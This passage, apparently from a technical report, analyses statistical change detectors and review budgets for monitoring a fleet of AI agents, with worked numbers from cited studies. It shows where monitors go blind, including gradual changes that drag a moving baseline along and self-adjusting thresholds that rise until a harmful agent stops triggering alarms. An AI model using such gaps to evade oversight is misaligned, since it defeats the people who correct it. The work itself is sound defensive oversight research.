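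*Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) measures practical detectors against an "oracle", a CUSUM that is given the distributions before and after the change. Practical detectors can fall well short of this ideal. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) looked for the point in a model's answer where made-up content begins. In theory, the delay at a 1% false-alarm rate could be as short as 1.3 tokens (the word fragments that models write). A CUSUM that learned its scores from data took 11 to 13 tokens in the cases it caught, still much faster than the 31 tokens of a simpler detector that scored each token separately.

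The fixed baseline is the hardest assumption to repair, because useful agents learn. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) simulated agents that exchanged information about a changing world. Control limits fixed at the start produced repeated false alarms as the agents learned. Limits recalculated from recent behaviour avoided these, but a harmful change that was gradual enough shifted the limits with it. With a moving baseline, even a sudden change is detectable only until the data from before it have left the window.

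CUSUM does not solve this problem, because the weakness is in the baseline it uses. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can accept all legitimate learning and also catch every slow adversary. They haven't proved this for monitors in general, but a better formula is unlikely to settle which changes are legitimate. People have to decide that, and reviews of randomly chosen actions still give them evidence after the baseline has moved.

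### E-detectors

*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) shows how to keep the guarantee on false alarms with fewer assumptions. The method is easiest to understand as a series of bets. Suppose that a new gambler arrives with every action, pays in $1 and bets that flags have become more common. Each flag multiplies the gambler's money by 3, and each unflagged action multiplies it by 0.98. When the chance of a flag is 1%, this is an almost exactly fair game, because 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 0.98 is about 1.

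The Shiryaev–Roberts total *R* is the money that all the gamblers hold together. In a fair game, they can't on average hold more than they have paid in, which is *n* dollars after *n* actions. If the alarm comes when they hold $10,000, they have on average paid in at least $10,000, so the alarm comes after at least 10,000 actions on average.

An *e-detector* is any running total that is never negative and obeys this rule. If *τ* is the moment somebody stops, by whatever rule they like, then while nothing has changed

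average of the total at *τ* ≤ average of *τ*

Nothing in the argument requires independent actions. It needs only that, given everything that has happened so far, the next bet is no better than fair. It also needs no probabilities for the observations themselves. Suppose the monitor gives each action a score *x* between 0 and 1, and the average score in normal work is at most *m*. A suitable multiplier is

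*L* = 1 + *λ* × (*x* − *m*)

where *λ* sets the size of the bet and can be anything from 0 to 1/*m*. With flags as the scores, *m* = 0.01 and *λ* = 2.02, this gives the same 3 and 0.98 as before. The organisation can therefore use the monitor's raw scores without having to model how they vary.

The size of the change doesn't have to be known either. Shin and colleagues run several e-detectors with different bets and average their totals, and the average is itself an e-detector. Taking the highest total instead would not, in general, keep the guarantee. With three bets, aimed at rates of 1.5%, 3% and 5%, the average is never less than a third of the highest total. For the agent, this delays detection by at most ln 3/0.0132, or about 83 actions.

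They tried the method on the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team's point margins over eight seasons. They assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points, and set the average run length before a false alarm to at least 1,000 games. The alarm came in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

They prove an upper limit on the delay when observations after the change are independent and the bet is aimed at the right rate. In the 1%-to-3% example, this limit is about 911 actions, or 1.8 days. It is longer than the estimate of 700 because it includes a margin for chance variation.

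E-detectors need fewer assumptions, but the remaining one can fail. If one flag makes the next much more likely, as with the agent that retries a command, the gamblers have better than fair odds and the guarantee no longer holds. An organisation can reduce this problem by treating each run as one observation, scored by the share of its actions that were flagged. Runs are less likely than neighbouring actions to depend on one another, though they may still do so if agents read each other's work.

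Shin and colleagues also assume that somebody knows what counts as normal. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, drop this assumption too. Their detector calculates a total for every candidate normal rate and raises an alarm only when even the smallest total passes the threshold, which means that no single unchanged rate can explain the data. This would suit an agent when a new model version has just made its old baseline useless. It detects falls as well as rises.

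The method still needs enough data on normal behaviour from before the change. A change on the first day looks the same as no change, as when an agent has overpaid refunds since it started.

Saha and Ramdas also give a stricter version, which controls the chance of ever raising a false alarm instead of the average time between false alarms. Its delay grows slowly, with the logarithm of the time before the change.

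### Testing a single run

Over 100 actions at the 3% rate, the agent's CUSUM total rises by about 1.3 on average, far below a threshold of 9.21. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, faced a similar shortage of evidence in 100-turn conversations where models had to track values such as budgets and stock levels. When the models could see the full conversation, their accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty turns.

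Şenol applied CUSUM, EWMA, Page–Hinkley and two other detectors to measures of the models' reasoning quality. None gave a reliable early warning across models, partly because a single conversation held so little data that only very large drops could be detected. Another reason was that the replies stayed coherent, and repeated replies became more alike, while the answers went wrong.

A test can work faster if it knows from past runs what failure usually looks like. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, start from a *verifier*, a model that scores each step of a run for how likely the run is to succeed. They then calculate

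*M* = probability of the scores so far in a failed run / their probability in a successful run

and stop the run when *M* passes a threshold. Strictly, this is not change detection. It asks whether the whole run belongs with the failures, and no moment of change enters the calculation. But *M* plays the same part as a single gambler's money, and the test can look at it after every step.

The two probabilities are unknown in practice, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate them by training a simple classifier for each step on past runs with known outcomes. Estimation errors would invalidate the fair-game guarantee, so the team sets the threshold from a separate group of successful runs, using the highest *M* each run reached and leaving a margin for chance variation.

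The tests of the method covered six sets of mathematics problems and factual questions. On one set, with a limit of 40% false alarms, the method caught 78% of the failing runs and wrongly stopped 31% of the successful ones. The verifier's raw scores caught 84% of the failing runs but stopped 60% of the successful ones. A few hundred past runs were enough to calibrate the method.

A 40% limit is far too high for the fleet, and a strict limit needs more data. With the settings in these tests, setting the threshold alone takes at least 116 successful runs for a 5% limit and 765 for a 1% limit. At one run per agent per day, the fleet could collect those in days if it had an easy way to confirm that a run succeeded. Examples of harm are scarcer. The classifier needs them because it also has to learn from failures, but the fleet's reviewers confirm only a few harmful actions a day. The method therefore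 seems better suited to ordinary task failure, which is common and often easy to check, than to rare harm.

### Monitors that run on a clock

All the detectors so far measure time by the number of observations. Many software monitors instead reduce the weight of old evidence as time passes, so that an error counts for half as much after a few minutes. The difference matters only when the pace of actions varies, as when an agent acts every second in a loop and then waits ten minutes for someone's approval.

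In *Bistable by Construction*, Modgil (2026) tested how much this matters on records of 20 coding runs, each with 25 to 59 actions. The monitor tracked a modelled "frustration" score that rose when things went wrong and lost half its excess every 150 seconds. It raised an alarm whenever the score was at or above 0.7. Modgil replayed the same runs with different gaps between actions. The last column counts runs in which the score was at or above 0.7 for at least 90% of the actions after it first reached that level.

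| Gap between actions | Runs that ever reached the threshold | Runs in near-constant alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 second | 20 of 20 | 20 |
| 5 seconds | 19 | 17 |
| 15 seconds | 14 | 2 |
| 30 seconds | 5 | 0 |
| 60 seconds | 1 | 0 |
| 150 seconds or more | 0 | 0 |

The agents did the same things in every row. At short gaps the monitor raised alarms almost constantly, and at gaps of 60 seconds or more it raised none in all but one run. A much simpler monitor, which added 0.15 to its score for every error and decayed at the same rate, showed the same pattern. A CUSUM that counted actions raised its alarms at the same points whatever the gap, as its formula implies.

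The CUSUM still may not have been well tuned. It added 1 for each error and subtracted 0.1 for every action, but errors made up between 9% and 64% of the actions in these runs, so in most of them its total would have kept climbing. Counting actions protects a detector from changes of pace, but it still needs a baseline error rate that fits the agent.

Modgil also timed five live runs of a small OpenAI model and found a median gap of 1.5 seconds, short enough to keep the monitor constantly in alarm. The corrected version of the paper withdraws the suggestion that this is typical of coding agents. Later work with larger models found longer gaps, and in the shorter sessions the monitor collected too little evidence to reach its ceiling. Each agent in the fleet takes 500 actions a day, or one every 173 seconds if evenly spaced. A monitor with a 150-second half-life would probably never raise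 an alarm at that pace.

Changing the alarm rule stopped the constant alarms but did not fix the lack of alarms at long gaps. Under the new rule, the alarm sounded only when the score rose past 0.7, and it could not sound again until the score had dropped below 0.5. It sounded at most three times in any run. Reviewers would get one alarm per episode instead of dozens, and the same rule could be added to a CUSUM.

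None of Modgil's triggers recovered the moments when people would have stepped in. On the one run with human labels, the triggers that responded to changes in the score matched two of the nine points that at least two annotators had chosen. Both matches came from a trigger that was active so often that some matches were inevitable. One run is very little evidence, but the annotators' choices may have been impossible to match, because the three trained annotators agreed on when to intervene only slightly more often than chance.

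## Setting alarm thresholds to fit the reviewers' time

A detector's threshold determines how many false alarms it raises, and people have to deal with each one. An organisation with a fixed number of reviewers can therefore set the threshold based on how much time they have for alarms.

### From review capacity to a threshold

Let *F* be the number of false alarms a day, *k* the number of reviews it takes to settle one, and *A* the number of daily reviews set aside for alarms. The alarms fit the budget if

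*F* × *k* ≤ *A*

If the detectors together watch *n* actions a day and each has the same ARL, they raise about *n*/ARL false alarms a day. The requirement then becomes

ARL ≥ *n* × *k* / *A*

Suppose reviewers look at 20 actions to resolve each alarm, a number that a later section justifies. With a guaranteed ARL of 10,000 actions for each agent, the fleet's 100,000 daily actions produce at most ten false alarms a day on average, which use 200 of the 500 reviews. With an ARL of 100,000, they produce at most one a day on average, which uses 20 reviews.

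| ARL for each agent | False alarms a day, at most | Reviews they use | Delay when an agent's flag rate rises from 1% to 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions | 10 | 200 | About 700 actions |
| 100,000 | 1 | 20 | About 875 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 2 | About 1,050 |

Moving from the first row to the second saves up to 180 reviews a day, or 15 hours of work, but delays the alarm for a changed agent by 175 actions, or about eight hours. If 1 in 100 of that agent's actions is harmful, the delay adds about two harmful actions per change. This tradeoff is very good if the harmful actions are badly worded emails, but questionable if they are large payments.

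The delay grows so slowly because, as in Lorden's formula, it depends on the logarithm of the ARL. The CUSUM total makes a series of attempts to reach its threshold *H*, each starting at zero and ending when the total either returns to zero or reaches *H*. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) uses this to calculate the ARL as

ARL = average length of an attempt / chance that an attempt reaches *H*

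While nothing has changed, the chance of reaching *H* is at most *e*^−*H*, so adding ln 10 to *H* makes a false alarm about ten times rarer. After a change, evidence accumulates, and reaching the higher threshold takes about 175 more actions. Accordingly, in a simulation by Halme and Koivunen, the worst-case delay grew linearly with the logarithm of the ARL.

The same formula shows why the actual ARL is so much longer than the guaranteed minimum. An attempt lasts at least one action, so the ARL is more than *e*^*H*. For this agent it is about 150 times *e*^*H*, because the average attempt lasts about 2.2 actions and its chance of success is only about 1.4% of *e*^−*H*. That chance is so low mainly because nearly every attempt ends at once with an unflagged action. If flags were independent and the normal rate were exactly 1%, the threshold in the first row would give the whole fleet one false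 alarm every two weeks rather than ten a day.

An organisation can start with the guaranteed threshold, replay old logs through the detector, and lower the threshold until the alarms fill most of the time set aside for them. It should leave the rest free because false alarms don't arrive evenly. With an average of ten a day, about one day in 20 would bring 16 or more, which would need at least 320 reviews. Reviewers also get worse as the work piles up, and *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) found that when reviewers tire, the safest policy is to escalate only some actions.

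All detectors share one false-alarm allowance. If the fleet ran a separate CUSUM on each of five signals, an ARL of 10,000 for each would allow 50 false alarms a day, and settling them would take twice the review budget. Raising each ARL to 50,000 brings the total back to ten a day but adds about 120 actions to the detection delay. Charts for groups of agents also use the allowance if they run alongside the charts for individual agents.

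### Alarm precision and the base rate

Having time for every alarm doesn't mean that the alarms are worth the time. *Alarm precision* is the share of alarms that correspond to real changes. If detectors catch *R* real changes a day and raise *F* false alarms,

precision = *R* / (*R* + *F*)

Suppose one real change occurs among the fleet's agents every ten days and the detectors always catch it, so *R* is 0.1 per day. With ten false alarms a day, precision is 0.1/10.1, or about 1%, and reviewers would review about 100 false alarms for each real one. With one false alarm a day, precision is 9%, and with one every ten days it is 50%.

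These are again worst cases. Under ideal conditions, the 10,000 threshold gives one false alarm every two weeks, and precision would be about 60%. The same threshold could therefore produce alarms that are nearly all false or mostly real, depending on how well the agents' flags fit the assumptions. An organisation can find out which by recording whether each alarm was real or false.

Low precision results more from the rarity of changes than from bad detectors. This is the base-rate effect, and Axelsson (2000) gave the classic statement of it for computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small network that produced a million log records a day and suffered two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. If a detector caught every trace and raised a false alarm on only 1 in 100,000 harmless records, 66% of its alarms would be real.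 If it caught only 70% of the traces, the figure would drop to 58%, a small change compared with the effect of the false-alarm rate. Counting each group of ten records as one event gives 100,000 events a day, the same as the fleet's actions. A false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would then produce 100 false alarms a day, and about 2% of alarms would be real.

Axelsson thought that with so few real alarms, a security officer would learn to ignore them all, even with enough time to investigate each one. He had no experiments on security staff to draw on, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. The problem persists. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large security operation in which about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks.

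The detector in Axelsson's example judged each record separately. Change detectors have an advantage over it when a harm continues, because they can wait for more evidence.

An organisation that wants a precision of at least *q* has a second limit on false alarms:

*F* ≤ *R* × (1 − *q*) / *q*

For one alarm in five to be real, the fleet can have at most 0.4 false alarms a day, which means an ARL of 250,000. This limit is stricter than capacity requires. Reviewers could easily handle one false alarm a day, at 20 reviews per alarm, but then only about one alarm in eleven would be real. When changes are rare, it is therefore better to set the threshold by precision than by capacity.

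*R* is also hard to know in advance, and it counts every real change, including harmless ones. If a month-end rise in invoices sets off the detector, the alarm is correct, but the reviewers find nothing wrong. The share of alarms that lead reviewers to a harmful action will therefore be lower than the alarm precision, so the organisation should record both.

### False discoveries across many agents

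Precision depends on how often agents change, which nobody controls. Statisticians who test many hypotheses at once prefer an error limit that holds regardless of which hypotheses are true. The *false discovery rate* (FDR) is the expected share of detections that are false, counted as zero when there are no detections. An FDR limit of 10% would seem ideal for a list of agents that may have changed.

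However, *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2026) proves that such a limit is incompatible with a finite ARL. If no agent ever changes, a detector with a finite ARL will still eventually raise an alarm, and everything on the list at that moment will be false. The worst-case FDR is therefore 100%, even if the first false alarm takes a century on average. This case is realistic, because people usually look at the list when an alarm sounds.

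A detector can keep the FDR low at every possible moment only if there is some chance that it never raises an alarm. Like the stricter detector of Saha and Ramdas, such a detector takes longer to catch a change the later the change comes. In one version that Dandapanthula and Ramdas describe, an agent that changed after a year of normal work could take about 1,800 more actions, or nearly four days' work, to trigger an alarm.

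Their compromise is to let the permitted error grow with the time spent monitoring. They call the new measure *error over patience* (EOP):

EOP = the largest possible value of (FDR when monitoring stops / average time until it stops)

The largest value covers every time at which agents might change and every rule people might use for stopping. If the EOP is at most *α*, then anyone who monitors for an average of at most *B* gets an FDR of at most *α* × *B*, whether they stop at the first alarm, after the fifth, or when the money runs out. An agent in the fleet takes 15,000 actions in 30 days, so an FDR of at most 10% over that period requires an *α* of 0.1/15,000, or 1 in 150,000.

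To meet this limit, each of the *K* agents gets its own e-detector, such as a Shiryaev–Roberts total. A program sorts the agents by their totals, highest first, and finds the largest number *r* for which the *r*th total is at least

*K* / (*α* × *r*)

It then reports the top *r* agents. With 200 agents, a single changed agent must reach a total of 30 million, which takes about 1,300 actions. If the 20 refund agents all change together, each must reach only 1.5 million, which takes about 1,080 actions. Evidence against some agents makes it easier to report others because a longer list can contain more false entries without raising the proportion that are false.

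Dandapanthula and Ramdas tested this rule on 100 simulated streams over 400 observations, with an FDR limit of 5%. The table gives the average number of observations needed to identify 80% of the changed streams.

| Rule | Runs with a false alarm when nothing changed | Delay, 10 streams change | Delay, 50 streams change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate charts, no allowance for the number of streams | 97% | 61 | 68 |
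| Separate charts, full allowance | 3% | 104 | 112 |
| Ranked rule | 3% | 85 | 77 |

If alarm thresholds don't account for the number of streams, a false alarm somewhere is almost certain, even when each chart looks strict on its own. The ranked rule removes most of those false alarms and adds a fairly small delay, especially when many streams change together. An older method in the simulation, which limits the FDR to 5% at any time fixed in advance, still raised a false alarm in 91% of runs where nothing had changed.

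The streams don't have to be independent, but each e-detector must remain a fair bet for someone who can see all the streams. Agents that copy each other's work could break this condition, because flags on one agent would help predict flags on another. Even with a 10% FDR, more than 10% of the alarms raised can be false. If no agent ever changed, every alarm would be false, though the fleet would have at most a 10% chance of raising any in the 30 days.

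The capacity equation is probably enough for deciding how many reviews to allocate to alarms, since reviewers' time depends on the number of false alarms and not on the share of alarms that are false. The ranked rule makes more sense when listing an agent has consequences beyond review, such as automatic suspension.

### Detectors in continuous use

Researchers usually test a drift detector by changing the data and checking whether it raises an alarm. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, also tested five common detectors on unchanged data. The data was a standard set of census records with 14 features, such as age and occupation. Each day for 30 days, the detectors compared a fresh random batch with the original data, so every alarm was false.

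The *population stability index* (PSI), popular in credit scoring, did worst. It divides a feature's values into bins, usually ten, and compares the share *p* of the original data in each bin with the share *q* of the new data. It then adds up (*q* − *p*) × ln(*q*/*p*) over the bins. By convention, a total above 0.2 triggers an alarm. With 50 records a day it raised an alarm on all 30 days, with 100 on 29 days, and with 200 on 1.6 days on average. Chance explains these alarms, because with ten bins random variation alone gives an average PSI of roughly 9 divided by the batch size. For 50 records that is 0.18, so a detector that checks many features will nearly always find one above 0.2. The fleet could use PSI on an agent's 500 daily actions, but its five daily flags are too few.

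The other four detectors raised far fewer false alarms, but a detector with few false alarms can still miss real changes. Maximum mean discrepancy, which compares whole records instead of single features, raised false alarms on fewer than one day in 50, but it did not detect the shift when Singh gradually added 20 years to everyone's age. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the distribution of each feature, raised almost as few false alarms and detected that shift on 90% of the days, starting after two days on average.

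Singh recommends a Bonferroni correction, which makes each test stricter as the number of tests grows, and reports that it greatly reduced false alarms. The advice is sound in general, but the detailed results don't support it because they are identical with and without the correction. Fourteen independent tests at the usual 5% level would produce a false alarm on about half of all days, yet the supposedly uncorrected Kolmogorov–Smirnov test produced almost none. The software may have already applied a correction.

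*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) tested a CUSUM on simulated medical data. The CUSUM monitored the gap between a risk model's error rates for two groups of patients, measured on 1,200 patients at a time. The 48 runs covered 16 diseases, with three sets of random data for each, and the gap shifted halfway through every run. The paper tested three thresholds, each a multiple of the normal variation in the gap.

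| Threshold | Shifts detected | Average lag when detected | False alarms | ARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times normal variation | 41 of 48 | 1.5 batches | 59 | 10 batches |
| 6 times | 40 of 48 | 2.5 | 27 | 21 |
| 8 times | 38 of 48 | 2.9 | 11 | 52 |

Raising the threshold removed four-fifths of the false alarms and lost only three detections, as expected from the logarithm. But detecting 40 shifts with 27 false alarms looks respectable only because every run contained a shift. If a shift came once in 1,000 batches, the middle threshold would produce about 48 false alarms per shift, and precision would be below 2%.

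The errors were also unevenly distributed across the three sets of random data. At the middle threshold, all 27 false alarms came from one set, and seven of the eight missed shifts came from another. The set with most of the misses had the noisiest baseline, which made the shift hardest to see and also gave that set the highest threshold. Roy and colleagues conclude that a threshold tuned on one population may not work on another. The exact pattern may not recur, since there were only three sets and the data are synthetic, but a fleet with 200 separate baselines has many chances for the same problem to occur.

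### Clustered flags and short baselines

Two features of agent data can raise the number of false alarms back towards the guarantee, or past it. One is that flags cluster. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a monitor that flags an agent's calls when the agent is leaking information. At a nominal false-flag rate of 5% per call, independent flags would have appeared in about 69% of episodes. The actual figure was 59%, because flags tended to fall in the same episodes.

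This modest amount of clustering leaves fewer episodes to open for someone who reviews flagged episodes one by one, but it causes many more false alarms in a CUSUM. If the fleet's flags always came in threes while the overall flag rate stayed at 1%, the true ARL at the 10,000 threshold would fall from about 1.5 million actions to about 10,000. The fleet would go from one false alarm every two weeks to ten a day.

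The organisation can count each cluster as one flag, or set the threshold by replaying logs with their clusters intact. Shuffling individual actions before the replay would destroy the clustering and make the detector look far better than it is, so resampling whole runs or whole days is safer.

The other difficulty is that nobody knows an agent's normal flag rate exactly. Ten days' work by one agent yields about 50 flags, and chance can easily make that count ten too low. If the baseline is set at 1% but the true rate is 1.2%, the same CUSUM will raise false alarms about nine times as often, even if the flags are independent.

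*Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (2011) measured this effect in simulated CUSUM charts with a target ARL of 100. When the baseline came from 50 observations, more than a fifth of the charts had a true ARL below 50, and only about half reached the target. The paper proposes a bootstrap method that simulates many baselines from the fitted one to estimate how far off the threshold could be. The designer then raises the threshold enough for 90% of charts to meet the target. In the simulations, this lengthened the detection delay only slightly.

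The average run length across charts can hide the problem. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) points out that estimated limits can cause more early false alarms even when they raise the average run length. A chart whose baseline is too high may go years without an alarm and raise the average, while another raises an alarm every week. A few agents in the fleet whose baselines happen to be too low could take up most of the review time reserved for alarms. The designer should check what share of charts meets the required average run length, and pool the baselines of agents that do the same job. Twenty similar agents produce about 1,000 flags in ten days, so pooling them reduces the uncertainty in the rate from about 14% for one agent to 3%.

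### Thresholds that adjust themselves

Since the right threshold is hard to calculate, it is tempting to let the detector find it. Alqithami does this for networks of learning agents. After every step, the detector changes its threshold *h* by the rule

new *h* = old *h* + *η* × (alarm − *α*)

Here "alarm" is 1 if the detector has just raised an alarm and 0 otherwise, *α* is the permitted share of steps with an alarm, and *η* is the size of the adjustment. The threshold rises after an alarm and falls slightly after each step without one. The version in Alqithami's algorithm is the one to implement, because a formula later in the same paper has the alarm term reversed. With that formula, the threshold would rise after every step without an alarm, and the detector would soon stop raising alarms.

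Alqithami proves that, if the agents' behaviour settles down, the share of steps with an alarm approaches *α* in the long run. That would keep the reviewers' workload steady without anyone modelling the flags. But the rule counts both real and false alarms, so if an agent changes for the worse and nobody fixes it, the threshold will rise until the new behaviour triggers alarms no more often than the old behaviour did.

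This could happen with a daily chart. Suppose the chart may raise an alarm for each agent on 5% of days, which is ten alarms a day for the fleet, and each alarm raises that agent's threshold by about one flag. For an agent with the normal five flags a day, the threshold settles at about ten. If the agent's flag rate then triples, the chart raises an alarm almost every day at first, on fewer than one day in five after about three weeks, and eventually on one day in 20, although the agent is still producing three times its usual number of flags.

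The first alarms still come on time. The main danger is that a reviewer wrongly dismisses them and then gets fewer and fewer later alarms that could correct the mistake. Alqithami makes the adjustments smaller over time, which slows this decline but also makes the threshold slower to adapt when normal work changes. Sharing one alarm allowance between detectors creates a similar risk. In Alqithami's scheme, when two detectors trigger together, the one that has used less of its allowance raises the alarm and the other's threshold goes up. An alarm about a new problem could therefore displace one about a persistent problem.

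It would be safer to adjust the threshold only after a reviewer has judged an alarm to be false, and to hold it fixed while an alarm is open. The threshold would then depend on the reviewers' judgment, so a second person should check some of the dismissed alarms before they are used to adjust it.

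## Do context-shift triggers beat uniform sampling?

A trigger can reveal harm dozens of times sooner than uniform sampling when the harm comes with a shift in something the organisation can see without a review. When nothing visible changes, a trigger does about as badly as uniform sampling. When the visible shift is harmless, the trigger can use up every review the organisation has. Cao (2026) showed these three results for prediction models, with proofs and experiments, in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*. Nobody seems to have run the same comparison on AI agents.

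### Three rules and their delays

In Cao's setting, a model makes one prediction per round. The inputs are free to see, but finding out whether a prediction was wrong takes a review. The organisation sets a limit *τ* on the error rate and wants an alarm soon after the true rate rises past it to some higher rate *r*. Besides the review budget *b*, two quantities determine the delay. *A* sets how rare false alarms must be, because the chance of one in the first *m* rounds may be at most *m*/*A*. And *h* measures how clearly the new error rate exceeds the limit:

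*h* = *r* × ln(*r*/*τ*) + (1 − *r*) × ln((1 − *r*)/(1 − *τ*))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between an error rate of *r* and one equal to the limit. The alarm depends only on reviewed predictions, because inputs can change a lot without causing harm. Inputs can affect only the timing of human review.

If people reviewed every prediction, an alarm would take about ln *A*/*h* rounds, where ln *A* is the evidence required and *h* is the average evidence per review. Uniform sampling produces one review every 1/*b* rounds, so it takes 1/*b* times as long. A *review-history rule* raises the review rate when the results of past reviews look bad. When reviews are scarce, it needs at least ln *A*/*h* + 1/*b* rounds. An *input trigger* makes people review every prediction once the inputs look unusual, which can reduce the delay to about ln *A*/*h*, the same as reviewing every prediction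 from the start.

The table applies these formulas, which leave out smaller terms, to the fleet's single bad agent, with *A* set to 10,000. After the change, 1 in 100 of the agent's actions is harmful. The limit is 1 in 1,000 and the reviewers are perfect, so *h* is about 0.014.

| Rule | Delay | The fleet's bad agent |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | ln *A*/(*b* × *h*) | About 131,000 actions, or 262 days |
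| Review-history rule | At least ln *A*/*h* + 1/*b* | At least 855 actions, or 1.7 days |
| Input trigger | ln *A*/*h* | About 655 actions, or 1.3 days |

Uniform sampling takes 40 days on average to find a first harmful action by this agent. The alarm takes 262 days because reviewers must find six or seven harmful actions before they have enough evidence that the rate is above the limit.

### Reviewing less while the results look good

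The standard review-history rule comes from Banerjee and Veeravalli (2012), in *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings*. Their version of CUSUM, DE-CuSum (for "data-efficient"), lets the total fall below zero instead of resetting it, and then skips observations while the total climbs back by a fixed amount *μ* per step. The more reassuring the last observations were, the longer the detector sleeps. The designer chooses *μ* to fit the budget, using

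share of observations taken ≈ *μ*/(*μ* + *D*)

where *D* is the average evidence against a change in one normal observation.

Suppose the fleet's reviewers use DE-CuSum to check 1 in 200 of an agent's actions, to detect a rise in harmful actions from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. One acceptable action lowers the total from zero to about −0.01, and the total takes 209 actions, or ten hours of the agent's work, to return to zero. A harmful action adds 4.6. Reviewers would then read every action until the total reached the alarm threshold or about 460 acceptable actions brought it back to zero.

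Banerjee and Veeravalli proved that DE-CuSum's delay exceeds that of an ordinary CUSUM by at most a constant, however rare the false alarms have to be. In their simulation of a shift of three-quarters of a standard deviation, using half of the observations added little delay, and using a quarter added about six observations. At the same budget, DE-CuSum detected the shift considerably faster than a CUSUM that chose its observations by coin toss. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a review of the field, reports that a Bayesian relative of DE-CuSum stays within 10% of the full-data delay while using less than half as many observations.

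Review-history rules look like an easy improvement on uniform sampling in tests that used a quarter or half of the data, but the fleet can review only one action in 200. The "constant" part of the delay depends on how long the detector goes between observations, so it can be the largest part at small budgets.

### Why past reviews can't remove the wait

If people check every hundredth round and a change comes just after a check, 99 rounds pass before the next one. Earlier results can't prompt a sooner check, because they all predate the change. Varying the gaps doesn't help either, because a rule that shortens some gaps has to lengthen others to stay within budget. Cao's proof measures each gap from the review that begins it, and shows that the average gap is at least about 1/*b* for any rule that keeps to the budget. Evidence of the change can start to accumulate only after this wait, so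 the total delay is the wait plus the time needed to gather enough evidence.

The proof uses Lorden's worst-case standard. With evenly spaced reviews, the average wait for a review after a change at a random moment would be only half the worst-case wait. If actions are chosen for review independently at random, the average wait is about 1/*b* whenever the change comes.

The result also needs a limit on early false alarms, because a long average run length (ARL) doesn't rule them out. Cao describes a rule that, with probability *b*, has people review everything from the start and uses a very high alarm threshold. Otherwise, it requests no reviews and raises an alarm immediately. Its average use of reviews is within budget, and its ARL is long because the rare full-review runs last so long. It also avoids the 1/*b* wait. But at the fleet's budget, it would begin with a false alarm 99.5% of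 the time. An organisation comparing detectors should therefore check how often each one raises a false alarm in its first week or month, as well as its ARL.

A trigger that monitors the inputs can respond between scheduled reviews if whatever raises the error rate also changes the inputs, because inputs arrive in every round. Cao proves this for a simple model in which the inputs follow a bell curve and their average shifts by a fixed amount. If the inputs don't change, every rule has to wait for the next scheduled review, including rules that monitor the inputs.

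For the fleet, 1/*b* is only 200 actions, or about ten hours of one agent's work. The rarity of harm delays a review-history rule far more. Even after the change, 99 in 100 of the bad agent's actions are acceptable, so the next dozen or so reviews will probably find nothing. DE-CuSum would keep to its normal pace until a reviewer found something harmful, which would take about 42 days, slightly longer than with uniform sampling. No other review-history rule could do much better, because the agent's record looks like a healthy agent's until that first find. The lower bound of 1.7 days is correct, but no review-history rule could come close to it. When harm is this rare, an adaptive rule has to use information other than review results.

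*MLDemon* (Ginart, Zhang and Zou, 2021), an early scheme, monitors a deployed model by combining unlabeled inputs, which are free, with a small number of expert labels, and decides when the next label is worth its cost. The labels are necessary because a model can start to fail while its inputs look normal. As Cao notes, the analysis of MLDemon assumes gradual drift, whereas DE-CuSum and Cao's own rules are designed to detect a sudden change. Later schemes such as Drift2Act set the size of each audit according to the strength of the drift.

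### Tests on census data

Cao tested the three rules on records from the US Census Bureau's 2018 American Community Survey. One model predicted whether a person's income was above a certain level, and another predicted whether their commute was longer than a certain time. Cao trained both on Californians and then switched them to people from another state. For income, the error rate was 17.1% in California and the limit was 20.1%. For commuting, the error rate was 30.9% and the limit was 34.4%.

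In three states per task, the error rate rose well past the limit. For instance, the income model was wrong for 27.8% of people in South Dakota, and the commuting model for 43.7% in Nebraska. Each run had 5,000 rounds of Californians followed by up to 200,000 rounds of people from the new state, and Cao did 500 runs in each setting. The input trigger compared the average inputs of each block of rounds with California's. If they differed enough, it triggered a review of every prediction in the next block. All three rules raised the alarm with the same kind of CUSUM, with *A* set to one million.

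The table gives the average number of rounds from the change to the alarm in two of the six harmful states. A run with no alarm counts as 200,000 rounds, so the averages for uniform sampling are too low wherever many runs had no alarm.

| State | Budget | Input trigger | Best review-history rule | Uniform sampling | Uniform runs with no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Dakota (income) | 1% | 1,156 | 3,972 | 82,920 | 1 of 500 |
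| | 0.5% | 1,225 | 7,010 | 155,557 | 152 |
| | 0.2% | 1,293 | 16,255 | 195,950 | 460 |
| Nebraska (commuting) | 1% | 838 | 3,715 | 77,356 | 1 of 500 |
| | 0.5% | 847 | 6,420 | 142,961 | 121 |
| | 0.2% | 858 | 16,682 | 193,592 | 446 |

The trigger's delay hardly changed as the budget shrank. In Nebraska, it stayed close to the 803 rounds that reviewing everything took. Across all six states, the best review-history rule was 3.4 to 19.5 times slower than the trigger. Uniform sampling was 70 to 100 times slower at a 1% budget, and at 0.2% it raised no alarm in at least 446 of 500 runs in every state.

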